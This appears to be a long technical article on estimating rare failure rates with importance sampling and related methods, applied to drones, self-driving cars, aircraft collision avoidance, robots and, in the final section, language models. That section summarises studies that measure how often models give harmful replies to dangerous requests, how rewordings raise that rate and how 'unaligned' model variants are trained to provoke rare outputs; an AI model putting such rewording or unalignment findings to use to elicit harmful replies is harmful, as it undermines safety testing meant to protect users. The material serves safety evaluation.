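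Terrain is part of the initial conditions, so changing the landing site changes p. If p gives such a cliff zero probability, importance sampling can't help, because a start with p = 0 has a weight of zero. If a tester had added a cliff anyway and the simulated lander had crashed, the crash would have added nothing to the estimated failure rate, but as a stress case it would have been enough to show engineers the problem with the filter. ispace said it would widen the scope of its landing simulations for the next two missions.

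### Reweighting the trials and reporting a range

If a tester doubts p but has kept the trials, the easiest remedy is to recalculate the estimate with a different nominal distribution. The tester replaces the old p in each weight with the new one and leaves q unchanged. Owen (2013), in *Importance Sampling*, lists this kind of sensitivity analysis among the method's uses. For the drone, the same 510 trials, reweighted to a standard deviation of 1.2, give an estimate of about 88 in a million, with a relative error of about 8%.

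Reweighting works only where the old trials cover the new distribution. In theory, the estimate's variance becomes infinite once the new standard deviation exceeds 1.41, although in practice the estimate gets worse gradually. With a standard deviation of 3, about 9% of crashes would come from gusts above 7.5, where on average fewer than one of the 510 draws would land. Reweighting also requires a record of every input whose distribution changes, so a tester who never recorded temperature can't later give cold mornings more weight.

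With reweighted results, the tester can report a range of failure rates instead of one. Standard deviations of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 give failure rates of 0.3, 3.4, 21 and 88 in a million. An operator who can tolerate 100 in a million doesn't need to know which standard deviation is right, but one who can tolerate only 10 in a million needs better wind data. The range depends on which alternatives the tester chose. All four here are bell curves, so the range does not allow for a tail of another shape.

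### The worst case over a set of distributions

A tester can avoid listing alternatives by considering every distribution within a distance δ of p and reporting the highest failure probability among them. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (Ahn, Chen and Zheng, 2026) measures distance by how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving a share m of the probability by a distance d adds m × d² to a total that can't exceed δ².

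The worst distribution spends this budget by pushing the nearest safe starts just into the failure region. If d(x) is the distance from a start x to that region, the worst-case failure probability is the nominal probability that d(x) ≤ u, where u solves

E[d(X)², counting only starts with d(X) ≤ u] = δ².

This replaces a search over infinitely many distributions with estimating the probability of an enlarged failure region under p, which importance sampling can do. In a test with two inputs and a worst-case probability of 3.1 in a million, importance sampling had a variance about 220,000 times lower than plain Monte Carlo.

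The answer can be very pessimistic. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2 is 0.2 away from the standard one, so a tester who wants to allow for it has to set δ to at least 0.2. Solving the equation for the drone with δ = 0.2 gives a worst-case failure probability of about 1.1%, more than 100 times the probability with a standard deviation of 1.2. This worst case comes from a distribution that no real wind would follow, in which every gust between about 2.3 and 4.5 has moved to exactly 4.5.

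Making the system safer lowers the worst-case failure probability far less than the nominal one, because the budget always allows a share of about δ²/γ² of the gusts to move from zero to the crash threshold γ. If the drone could withstand gusts up to 9, its nominal failure probability would be about 1 in 10¹⁹, but the worst case would still be at least 1 in 2,000.

The set therefore needs as much justification as p did. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) treats the choice of set as a modelling decision and describes each set as a stress test against one type of change in the tail. For the drone, the set of all bell curves with standard deviations up to 1.2 has a worst case of 88 in a million. That figure is much easier to defend if the tester has good reason to believe in the bell curve. Ahn and colleagues' proof that their method is efficient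 covers only normal inputs and convex failure regions, which excludes a drone that crashes in gusts from either side. The method also needs the distance from any start to the failure region, which a tester with a black-box simulator usually cannot compute.

### Trials outside the assumed range

Testers can also reserve some trials for conditions that p excludes, such as larger tilts, stronger winds or unfamiliar terrain. These trials are stress cases, so testers should report their results separately from the failure rate.

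It helps to estimate how often real runs will start outside the assumed range. If a share ε of them do, the true failure probability could exceed the estimate by as much as ε. With a range that covers 99.9% of real starts, the estimate could therefore miss up to one failure per 1,000 runs, however small the estimate is. By the rule of three, showing that ε is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 logged runs that all start inside the range. A plain test needs as many runs to show the same limit for the failure probability itself, but the runs used to bound ε can come from ordinary operation and don't have to be dangerous.

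### When the simulator is wrong

All the errors above are in p. If the simulator has the wrong physics, or its other drivers and pedestrians behave unrealistically, the error is in f(x), the probability that a given start leads to failure.

Dietrich and colleagues' test of adaptive cruise control had this kind of error. The simplified model overstated the car's braking, so some starts that it classified as safe led to collisions. Reweighting changes only how much each outcome counts, so it can't correct an outcome that the model got wrong.

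If the doubtful part of the simulator is a single number, such as braking strength, the tester can treat it as an uncertain parameter and include it in x. This is much harder for the behaviour of other road users, which depends on what the car does. Corso and colleagues assume in their survey that the system and environment are fixed and only the disturbances vary, so the methods they cover do not test the simulator.

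### Checking simulated rates against operation

ISO 21448, an international standard for the safety of driver assistance and automated driving, requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in the field. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that this includes checking the accuracy of the risk estimate made at release. The paper reviews ways of reducing the road testing needed before release and finds none that could fully replace road testing. Importance sampling could in principle make road tests more efficient by favouring difficult routes, but the review found no study that had tried it. A major obstacle is specifying p, because describing a route takes a great many variables.

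A manufacturer can check the nominal distribution p and the simulator separately. It can check p by comparing it with recorded real starting conditions. It can then run the simulator from those same conditions and compare the simulated outcomes with the real ones. Both checks are worth doing because errors in p and in the simulator can cancel out and make the overall failure rate look right.

Comparing the recorded starting conditions with the assumed ones gives the earliest warning. After 200 flights, the standard deviation of the recorded gusts has an error of about 5%, so a true value of 1.2 would stand out from the assumed 1, while the expected number of crashes is only 0.02. However, the partly blocked sensor affects one reading in 1,000, so it would probably not show up in 200 readings.

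Counting failures checks the whole estimate at once, but takes much longer. Suppose the operator rejects the estimate of 3.4 in a million if two or more drones crash in the first 50,000 flights. If the estimate is right, the chance of a false alarm is about 1%. If the true rate is 88 in a million, the operator will detect the error about 93% of the time, but an average of more than four drones will crash during those flights.

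## What have these methods found in vehicles, aircraft and robots?

The most direct way to check a weighted estimate is to run a very long plain Monte Carlo test in the same simulator. This shows whether the proposal distribution missed failures, but it can't expose errors in the physics or the nominal distribution, because the estimate and the test share both. Only some published applications include such a test, and their results deserve more trust than the others.

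### Aircraft encounters

Engineers test collision avoidance systems on simulated encounters in which two aircraft come close. These simulations depend on a realistic model of how aircraft move at close range (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2009, *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft*). Analysts fit such models to radar recordings and use them as the nominal distribution. Each trial draws one encounter, so the test gives the probability of a near mid-air collision per encounter. Multiplying this probability by the number of encounters per flight hour gives an hourly rate, so engineers don't have to simulate the hours in which no other aircraft is near.

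According to the survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a good proposal for such encounters is hard to choose. Kim and Kochenderfer used the cross-entropy method to find one in *Improving Aircraft Collision Risk Estimation using the Cross-Entropy Method* (2016). Corso and colleagues report that Kim and Kochenderfer chose proposals from a family of distributions that includes the bell curve and can be refitted with a simple formula. Methods of this kind usually refit the proposal to the worst 1% to 20% of trials.

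Plain Monte Carlo is often practical for a single aircraft system. At the later ACAS X prototype's rate of 1.7 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, estimating the rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 590,000 encounters. Comparing two systems takes more. If one system's rate is 20% lower than the other's, each needs about 850,000 encounters for the difference to reach two standard errors. If the difference is only 2%, each needs more than 100 million. (Running both systems on the same encounters reduces these numbers.) Importance sampling is therefore most useful for judging small improvements.

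Delecki and colleagues checked the cross-entropy method on aircraft against an independent reference and found that its average error was about half that of plain Monte Carlo. Thipphavong, an engineer at NASA, compared standard and accelerated Monte Carlo estimates for a proposed ground-based system that keeps aircraft apart automatically, then used the accelerated version to study how the collision risk depends on the failure rates of the system's components. *Efficient Estimation of Probability of Conflict between Air Traffic Using Subset Simulation* reports that subset simulation can cut the number of samples by a factor of ten or more.

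### Highway driving

In an early application to cars, Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen (2006) studied a simple adaptive cruise control problem in *Adaptive importance sampling for probabilistic validation of advanced driver assistance systems*. They ran the simulation in rounds and built each new proposal distribution from the previous round's results, using a kernel density estimate (a sum of small bumps of probability, one on each sample).

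Twelve years later, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, by O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, applied the cross-entropy method to whole driving systems, including one that steered from camera images. In each trial, the test car and five others drove about 2 kilometres of a simulated Interstate 80 in California.

The nominal distribution covered the starting conditions and the behaviour of the other drivers. The researchers chose simple ranges for the starting positions, angles and speeds, with speeds, for example, between 10 and 20 metres per second. For the other drivers, they trained several neural networks to imitate the traffic in videos of the real road, then fitted a bell curve to 404 of the networks' internal weights. Each trial drew a new set of weights, so the other drivers drove slightly differently each time.

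Each run's danger score was its shortest time to collision, and a run counted as dangerous if that time fell below a threshold. For a car that drove by lidar (laser ranging), O'Kelly and colleagues also did 1.3 million plain runs as a reference. The table gives dangerous runs per million, with standard errors.

| Threshold (seconds) | Plain, 1.3 million trials | Plain, 100,000 trials | Weighted, 100,000 trials |
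|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12 ± 3 | 20 ± 14 | 20 ± 9 |
| 0.15 | 81 ± 8 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

At the two rarest thresholds, the weighted estimates agree with the long test and have smaller errors than a plain test of the same size. At 0.19 seconds, the weighted estimate is 19% too low, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. This could be chance, or the proposal may have covered part of the failure region poorly. At 0.20 seconds, the weighting gave no benefit, as one would expect, because the researchers had fitted the proposal to the 0.14 threshold.

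These figures exclude the search for the proposal, which took 100 rounds of 5,000 trials. If the tester had run all 600,000 trials as plain Monte Carlo, the standard error at 0.14 seconds would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of the weighted test. Plain Monte Carlo would therefore have been the better choice for one estimate of one car.

The search took much less computation for the camera-based system, whose simulations ran about 15 times slower. O'Kelly and colleagues reused the settings from the lidar car and searched with 20,000 trials, and saw similar behaviour with 2,000. The resulting proposal distribution produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling.

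Nobody ran a long reference test for this system. The researchers compared 50,000 weighted trials with 50,000 plain ones, and the weighted estimate was lower at all four thresholds. At the 0.24-second threshold, it was 190 per million, compared with 432 for the plain test, again a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. The plain estimate is based on about 22 dangerous runs, and its standard error doesn't depend on how well a proposal covers the failures, so it is probably more reliable.

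The paper's headline speed-up of 2 to 20 times is the increase in the number of dangerous runs, not the reduction in the trials needed for an estimate. Its second headline figure, a speed-up of 10 to 300 times per processor over driving on real roads, also includes the simulator's speed, which was up to 30 times real time.

The gains were modest partly because the test had about 500 random inputs, and biasing many inputs makes the importance weights unstable. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore shifted the average of each driver-model weight by at most 0.01 in the proposal distribution, which also kept the simulated drivers' behavior reasonably human.

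The proposal distribution was informative for engineers. It placed the other cars so that they boxed in the test car, and it raised the speed of the cars behind by 20%. It also produced many sideswipes, partly because the researchers calculated the danger score using the time to collision from the centre of the car, which was lower for a hit from the side than for one from the front or rear.

### From testing critical moments to training on them

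Most moments of a drive don't affect whether it ends in a crash, so biasing them only adds noise to the weights. In the earlier example with 1,000 irrelevant disturbances, shifting all of them raised the average failure weight 22,000-fold, but shifting only ten would raise it by about 10%. A tester who knows which moments are critical can therefore bias those strongly and leave the rest unchanged.

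Shuo Feng of Tsinghua University and co-authors have developed this idea for automated cars. In 2021, Feng's group published a driving test that mixed natural traffic with adversarial behaviour to estimate rare crash rates. A 2023 paper in *Nature* used reinforcement learning for safety validation. In a 2026 paper in *Nature Communications*, the group moved from testing cars to training them. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, July 2026), a robot study with Feng as corresponding author, summarises this earlier work.

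The 2026 method looks for avoidable crashes and near misses and gives those moments more weight in training. This produces a specialist driver that takes over when the predicted risk is high. *Real-time Prediction of Intermediate-Horizon Automotive Collision Risk* (2018) had already used biased starts to train a model instead of estimating a rate. It generated dangerous driving scenes with the cross-entropy method and used them to train a program to predict collisions.

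The best proposal for training follows from the same mathematics as the best one for testing. Training adjusts a policy (the program that chooses the robot's or car's actions) along a gradient, which is the average over many starts of the direction that would most improve it. Write g(x) for the gradient at start x. The proposal that gives the least noisy estimate of the average is

q*(x) proportional to p(x) × |g(x)|,

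where |g(x)| is the length of the gradient. If the aim is to reduce failures, a start from which every possible driver would crash has a gradient of zero, because no adjustment helps. A tester who wants the crash rate should sample that start often, but a trainer should ignore it.

### A four-legged robot on random terrain

Work by He and colleagues extends this approach to robots. They run the robot's current policy, record which trials fail, and train a failure predictor on the outcomes. They then use the predictor to steer data collection towards risky conditions, and train a specialist policy on the new data. During operation, a switch chooses between the specialist and original policies by comparing the predicted risk with a threshold.

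Biased collection changes how often each condition appears in the training data. To correct for this, the program redraws examples from the collected data with probabilities proportional to their importance weights. The correction is only approximate because it uses normalised weights. It also can't restore conditions that were never collected.

The main simulated test used Go2, a four-legged robot. At each step, the simulator could place a bump or a dip near the robot. The obstacle's distance, sideways offset, radius and height each had ten possible values, which gives 10,000 combinations. A trial failed if the robot fell, hit its body or thigh too hard, got stuck or ran out of time.

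All 10,000 shapes were equally likely in the nominal distribution, so the failure rate applies to evenly random terrain rather than any real place. The proposal distribution depended on the robot's state. If no shape had a risk score above 0.3, the program drew from all of them evenly. Otherwise, it made 1% of its draws evenly and the rest in proportion to the scores, unless the weight built up so far had triggered a guard against too much bias. Each trial's weight was the product of the ratios at every step.

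The original and final policies each went through about 120,000 weighted trials.

| Policy | Failures per 10,000 trials |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.58 |
| Three rounds of guided training | 2.48 |
| Six rounds of guided training | 2.43 |
| Six rounds, with a lower switching threshold | 1.47 |
| Random training data, best of three rounds | 3.57 |
| Random training data, with switching | 3.38 |

Training with the threshold at 0.8 accounts for 1.15 of the total fall of 2.11, and nearly all of that 1.15 came in the first three rounds. The other 0.96 came from lowering the threshold to 0.5, so that the specialist took over more often. The comparison with random data is imprecise because the two versions also used different training settings.

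In nearly 120,000 matched trials, the final policy succeeded in 681 where the original had failed, but failed in 335 where the original had succeeded. Both are raw counts from the biased test, so they are higher than they would be on even terrain. They do show that the proposal was effective at finding failures, since the original policy failed at least 681 times, compared with about 43 expected in a plain test of the same size.

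He and colleagues report no plain test of the robot, so the true rates are unknown, and they do not give a speed-up figure. They calculate that about 280,000 plain trials of the original policy would produce 100 failures, which would give a relative error of about 10%. Their results for this robot cover eleven configurations and about 1.3 million weighted trials. Running the plain trials as well would have added about a fifth to that number and made the 3.58 figure much easier to trust.

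### Robot arms, in simulation and on a table

Another of their experiments gives better evidence for the training method. In it, a simulated robot arm stacked cubes and inserted pegs while random forces pushed on it. The original policy failed in 5.84% of trials. After twelve rounds, the policy with guided training failed in 2.34%, and the one with random training data failed in 3.36%. Both used the same optimiser settings in each round, and neither used the switch.

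He and colleagues measured the rates of the two retrained policies with 25,000 plain trials per task, and that of the original policy with about 100,000, so no weights or proposals could distort them. The gap between 2.34% and 3.36% is almost ten standard errors, enough to settle which of these two trained policies was better. The researchers did not test how much the results would differ if either method were trained again.

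The results were weaker for two sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO and RoboTwin, in which the robot acts on camera images and written instructions. On LIBERO, failures fell from 1.87% to 1.40%. The policy with random data and its own switch reached 1.68%, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two new systems includes zero. On RoboTwin, failures fell from 14.4% to 13.3%. Over 1,000 trials, the new system fixed 19 failures and introduced 8. Without the switch, the specialist did worse than the original policy on both sets.

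In the physical experiment, a robot arm had to put a banana on a plate. Here p was the distribution of randomly generated object positions, and He and colleagues drew 50 test scenes from a biased proposal and ran each policy on all of them.

| Policy | Estimated failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.2% | 6.2% to 16.7% |
| Random training data | 18.1% | 9.4% to 28.3% |
| Random training data, with switching | 8.5% | 4.6% to 13.1% |
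| Specialist alone | 6.1% | 1.8% to 11.9% |
| Specialist with switching | 3.7% | 1.3% to 6.6% |

The intervals for the original and final systems overlap slightly, which doesn't by itself rule out a real difference. Both policies faced the same scenes, so an interval for the paired difference would be more informative. He and colleagues give paired intervals for some comparisons, but not for this one.

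The 3.7% is also calculated from recorded trials of the two policies. The switch chooses once, from the first camera image, so the researchers could apply it to the recordings afterwards. It picked the specialist in 42 scenes and the original policy in 8, and they counted the recorded outcome of whichever policy it picked. This is a reasonable shortcut, but the combined system never ran those 50 trials.

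The improvement from switching seems to come from one trial. The estimated gain over the specialist alone is 2.33 percentage points, with an interval from 0 to 6.99. The upper end is exactly three times the estimate, and resampling 50 trials produces an interval of this shape when a single trial accounts for the whole difference.

The effective sample size of the 50 trials was 12.4, but this understates the precision of the failure estimates because, as with the drone, it covers all the trials, including harmless ones with large weights. Judging by the interval widths, the weighted test was about as precise as 140 plain trials for the original policy and 190 for the final one. That would reduce the number of trials needed by a factor of about three to four, which is useful when a person has to supervise every trial. But intervals based on a handful of failures are often too narrow, and nobody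 ran a plain test on the table to check the estimates.

### Training on varied critical cases

He and colleagues also ran a small controlled test of why the choice of training data matters. A neural network had to sort two-dimensional points into two classes. A simple rule gave the right answer in ordinary regions, but ten small "critical" regions near the boundary contained exceptions. The researchers trained the network on two pools of data, each with 10 critical and 100 ordinary examples per batch.

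| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Critical regions covered | 1 | 10 |
| Ordinary regions covered | 10 | 1 |
| Accuracy on the nine critical regions missing from A | 45% | 77% |
| Accuracy on ordinary regions | 92% | 71% |

The accuracies are averages over ten repetitions. Guessing would give about 50%, so the network trained on pool A learned nothing useful about the exceptions it had not seen. The comparison doesn't test whether varied training helps with entirely new cases, because pool B included all nine of those regions.

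The argument for variety is that repeated examples add little new information. If the gradients of N training examples have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N times the variance of a single example's gradient. For ten examples, that factor is 0.1 if they are uncorrelated, 0.55 if the correlation is one half, and 1 if they are effectively identical. He and colleagues did not measure this correlation for their robots.

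The loss of accuracy on ordinary regions is consistent with the results for two of the specialists, which did worse than the original policy when used alone. It supports keeping the original policy and switching between it and a specialist. But the size of the loss depends on the design of the test. A third pool of 110 examples, in the same proportions, could have covered all ten critical regions once each and all ten ordinary regions ten times each. The experiment didn't include such a pool, so its results don't establish how much accuracy on ordinary regions a tester has to give up for variety.

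### One failure predictor with three jobs

The walking and banana experiments each used a single failure predictor to choose the training conditions, operate the switch and choose the test conditions. He et al. present this as a convenience because testing needs no separate model, but one mistake in the predictor can affect all three stages.

Suppose the predictor wrongly scores one of the banana's positions as safe. The collection stage will rarely pick that position, so the specialist gets little practice with it. The switch will tend to select the original policy, which fails from that position. The test will rarely include the position either, so the estimate will probably miss those failures.

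Suppose such positions make up 5% of real starts and always lead to failure. The collection stage kept a 10% share of ordinary draws. If the test did the same, these positions would appear in about 0.5% of trials, and 50 trials would have a 78% chance of containing none. If none appeared and the test estimated a failure rate of 3.7%, the true rate would be about 8.7%. In the other 22% of tests, each failure from a position with the lowest possible score would have a weight of 10 and raise the estimate by 20 percentage points.

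The walking robot has some protection against this. When the predictor detects no dangerous terrain, the program draws shapes evenly, so failures in those moments appear at their natural rate. Failures can still be missed when the predictor rates one shape as dangerous but gives a score of zero to another that is actually dangerous. If such cases cause one failure in 10,000 trials, a plain test of 120,000 trials would contain about 12 of them. A biased test of the same size, which draws them a hundred times less often, would have about an 89% chance of containing none.

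A blind spot of that size would raise the true rates of both policies by 1 in 10,000, to 4.58 and 2.47 per 10,000. The final policy would still be better, but by 46% instead of the reported 59%. The switch limits this problem in one respect, because the specialist takes over only where the predictor predicts risk. The biased test samples those moments heavily, so it is well suited to catching new failures that the specialist causes.

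He and colleagues chose the switching thresholds on separate validation trials, then fixed them, the predictor and the policies before the final tests. They recorded the probability of every draw, used the ordinary unbiased estimator, and drew a share of the conditions evenly so that none had zero probability. They also gave the policy trained on random data the same predictor and its own switch, so that the benefit of switching would not be attributed to guided training. For three of the five sets of experiments, they measured failures with plain trials, so that a blind spot in the predictor could not cause the test to miss them.

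The paper acknowledges that its intervals cover only the random scatter of the trials, and leave out uncertainty in the predictor and in the choice of threshold. For the banana task, the predictor learned from 99 trials with none held back for checking, so its accuracy on new positions is unknown. The paper also states that its results are not a safety certification for robots among people.

A second predictor, trained separately and used only for testing, would be less likely to share the first one's blind spots, although two models that learn from similar data can make similar mistakes. A test that doesn't use a predictor to choose starting conditions avoids this problem.

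### Savings, reference tests and service records

The savings from importance sampling alone vary widely and are often much smaller than the headline figures. Zhao and colleagues, who described each cut-in with three inputs, reported savings of a factor of about 16 for conflicts and 70 for crashes. The 2018 DeepMind study reported factors of 14 and 34 for estimation. On the highway, with about 500 inputs, O'Kelly and colleagues report that weighting cut the variance for the lidar car by a factor of 2 to 16, depending on the threshold, compared with a plain test of the same size. The standard errors at the four thresholds in the table imply smaller factors, between about 1 and 4. All of these figures exclude the computation used for the search.

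The errors also tend to be underestimates. For the two highway systems, seven of the eight weighted estimates were lower than the plain ones, though estimates for the same car share trials and are not independent. The cross-entropy estimates for the inverted pendulum were also too low. A tester without a long reference test should therefore worry more about underestimating than overestimating.

All the reference rates here come from simulators rather than service records. The highway study and the walking robot's results have no operating record to compare against, because the first tested research software in a simulator and the second used uniformly random terrain. For aircraft, radar recordings supply the nominal distribution, so service data has been used to make the estimates but not to check them. The landing simulations for ispace's lunar lander can be compared with a real flight,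 and the crash showed that they had left out the terrain on the way to the landing site.

Robot arms would be the easiest systems to start with when checking weighted estimates against real trials, because they still fail often. Estimating a failure rate of 3.7% with a relative error of 20% would take about 650 plain physical trials. At the original policy's failure rate of 11.2%, it would take about 200.

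## Do the methods work for language models?

A trial of a language model starts with a prompt, the text a user gives it, and ends with a reply. The model writes the reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program usually draws one at random. The prompt is the initial condition x, the random draws are Z, and f(x) is the probability that the reply to x is harmful.

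Testers need to distinguish these two sources of failure. Suppose one model always gives a harmful reply to one prompt in a million and never to the others, while a second model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful reply each time it is run, whatever the prompt. Both have a failure probability of 1 in a million. If a tester runs 1,000 prompts 10,000 times each, the second model will produce about ten harmful replies, but the first will almost certainly produce none.

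The two sources also differ in how well the tester knows the nominal distribution, p. For replies, the model supplies the probability of every token, so a tester with access to those probabilities knows p exactly. For prompts, p is the distribution of what users will ask, and nobody has a formula for it.

### Random prompts and fixed replies

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, varied only the prompt. Their models always chose the most likely next token, so the prompt determined whether a model failed, which meant choosing one particular token. The models had only one, two or four layers, and the prompts were artificial, such as strings of random English words. The researchers drew each token of a prompt independently, so they knew p(x) exactly.

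For each model and each of eight kinds of prompt, a reference test ran 4.3 billion random prompts, and 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000 were picked. Each estimation method then had a budget of 65,536 model calls. Even the reference test is imprecise for the rarest tokens, since a one-in-a-billion token turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, which gives a relative error of about 50%.

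Their importance sampling methods drew prompts from a proposal of the form

q(x) proportional to p(x) exp(s(x)/T),

where s(x) measures how strongly the prompt pushes the model towards the target token and T controls how far the proposal departs from p. One version scored each token of the prompt separately. The other scored the whole prompt, so it could also find tokens that matter only in combination.

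A different method, quadratic logit decomposition, doesn't need a prompt that triggers the failure. It runs the model on ordinary prompts and records the activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes its token scores. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, then joins every first part to every second part. With 65,536 prompts, this gives 4.3 billion synthetic cases, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

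Importance sampling did best, and both approaches beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate r̂ of a true rate r by the loss

r/r̂ − ln(r/r̂) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Many estimates were zero, so the researchers first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a tester of a new system would not have.

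*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) objects to this adjustment and proposes a loss that stays finite at zero. The paper also applies a form of subset simulation to the activations. When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the strongest older one on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. The ranking therefore depends on which error matters more to the tester. The new method also samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, so a poor fit biases the result.

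### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer may have a few hundred test prompts but expect many thousands of prompts after deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the highest f(x) among the prompts expected after deployment. Their method uses the fact that a prompt has some probability of producing a harmful reply even if it hasn't produced one yet.

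They convert each f(x) into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln f(x)). Extreme value theory suggests that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ follows a straight line, aψ + b, where a is negative. Setting that share to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds, and converting back gives the matching probability Q(n):

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

(The paper prints the first formula with the sign of b reversed.) The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample.

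Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks in size by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and under the formula, it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts. It is 4.5 for one prompt in 10,000 and about 3.4 for one in 100,000. For the worst of 100,000 prompts, about 4 of every 10,000 replies should be harmful.

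Jones and colleagues tested this on several of Anthropic's Claude models, with prompts that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. In most tests, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which the model can compute without generating any replies. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

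The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one reply in a deployment of up to 500,000 prompts would be the harmful sentence. This chance can be high even when every prompt has a low f(x). Their forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Counting one fixed sentence misses replies that give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled replies and searched them for a keyword, and the average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. But this test only covered failures common enough to appear in 100 to 500 replies per prompt. All the forecasts also assume that prompts in deployment come from the same source as the sampled prompts, and an attacker who adapts to the model would break that assumption.

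### One prompt and many replies

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, kept the prompts fixed and studied the replies. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get around the models' safety training. A sixth model classified each reply as harmful or not. The table compares a single reply, made by always choosing the most likely token, with 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request.

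| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test that samples one reply per request would rate Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as equally safe and would miss nearly all the requests that either model sometimes answers harmfully.

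Generating ten thousand replies per request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. Their proposal distribution is a variant of the same model in which harmful replies are more common. The weight of a reply is the product of one ratio per token, as with the drone's 25 gusts. They could also blend the original model into the variant at every token. This caps every ratio but hardly limits the weight of a long reply, as with a defensive mixture chosen afresh for each gust.

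The weighted estimates matched the plain ones with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. That saving was shown only for failure probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 and above, because a reference test of 10,000 replies can't check anything much rarer. At 1 in 10,000, the reference estimate depends on a single harmful reply. The comparison also left out every request for which the reference test found no harmful reply, about a quarter of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B and four-fifths for Olmo-3-7B.

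Because estimating the rate of harmful replies to each prompt took little compute, Angell and colleagues could study the effect of wording. They had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated rate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewording. Nobody can verify the 5 in a trillion, and it may be too low because the proposal missed some kinds of harmful reply. The high estimates are more reliable, since plain sampling from the worst rewordings quickly produced harmful replies. A low rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the rate is low for other wordings of the same request.

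The researchers then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst failure probability among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the split was random, so almost every request had rewordings in both groups. The result supports predictions for new wordings of familiar requests, but doesn't show how well the method predicts failures on entirely new requests.

### Rates as low as one in a billion

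To check estimates of much rarer events, a tester needs events whose true probability can be calculated another way. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, mostly used the event that a chosen token appears somewhere in the reply. At each step of an ordinary reply, the model assigns a probability to the token coming next. Averaged over replies, the sum of these probabilities up to the token's first appearance exactly equals the event's probability. Every reply contributes to the average, including those without the token, so the reference rates had errors of about 1% even for events with probabilities near one in a billion.

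The study covered 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The proposal was again a variant of the model that produced the event more often, and the program trained a new variant for each event. The relative error of n weighted replies then satisfies

(relative error)² = (1/n) [(1 − h)/h + D/h],

where h is the share of the variant's replies that contain the event. D is zero if the variant makes every way of producing the event more likely by the same factor, and grows as the factors become more uneven. If half the replies contain the event and D is zero, 100 replies give a relative error of 10%. If D is 9, the same error takes 1,900 replies, although the event appears just as often.

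The researchers estimated the probabilities of single-token events in 50-token GPT-2 replies. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, getting 95% of estimates within a factor of ten took about 1,100 weighted replies on average, compared with 92 million plain ones. This reduced computation about 950-fold, even after counting the computation used to train the variant. The saving stayed above 800-fold at every accuracy the researchers plotted, and for shorter replies too.

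The savings were much smaller for events that required three tokens. They were 35-fold when the tokens had to appear in a set order and 11-fold when any order would do. This is partly because these events were less rare, at about 1 and 4 in a million respectively, so plain sampling found them more easily. For a three-token event with a probability of 2.6 in 1,000, testing with a trained variant took about 60 times as much computation as plain sampling.

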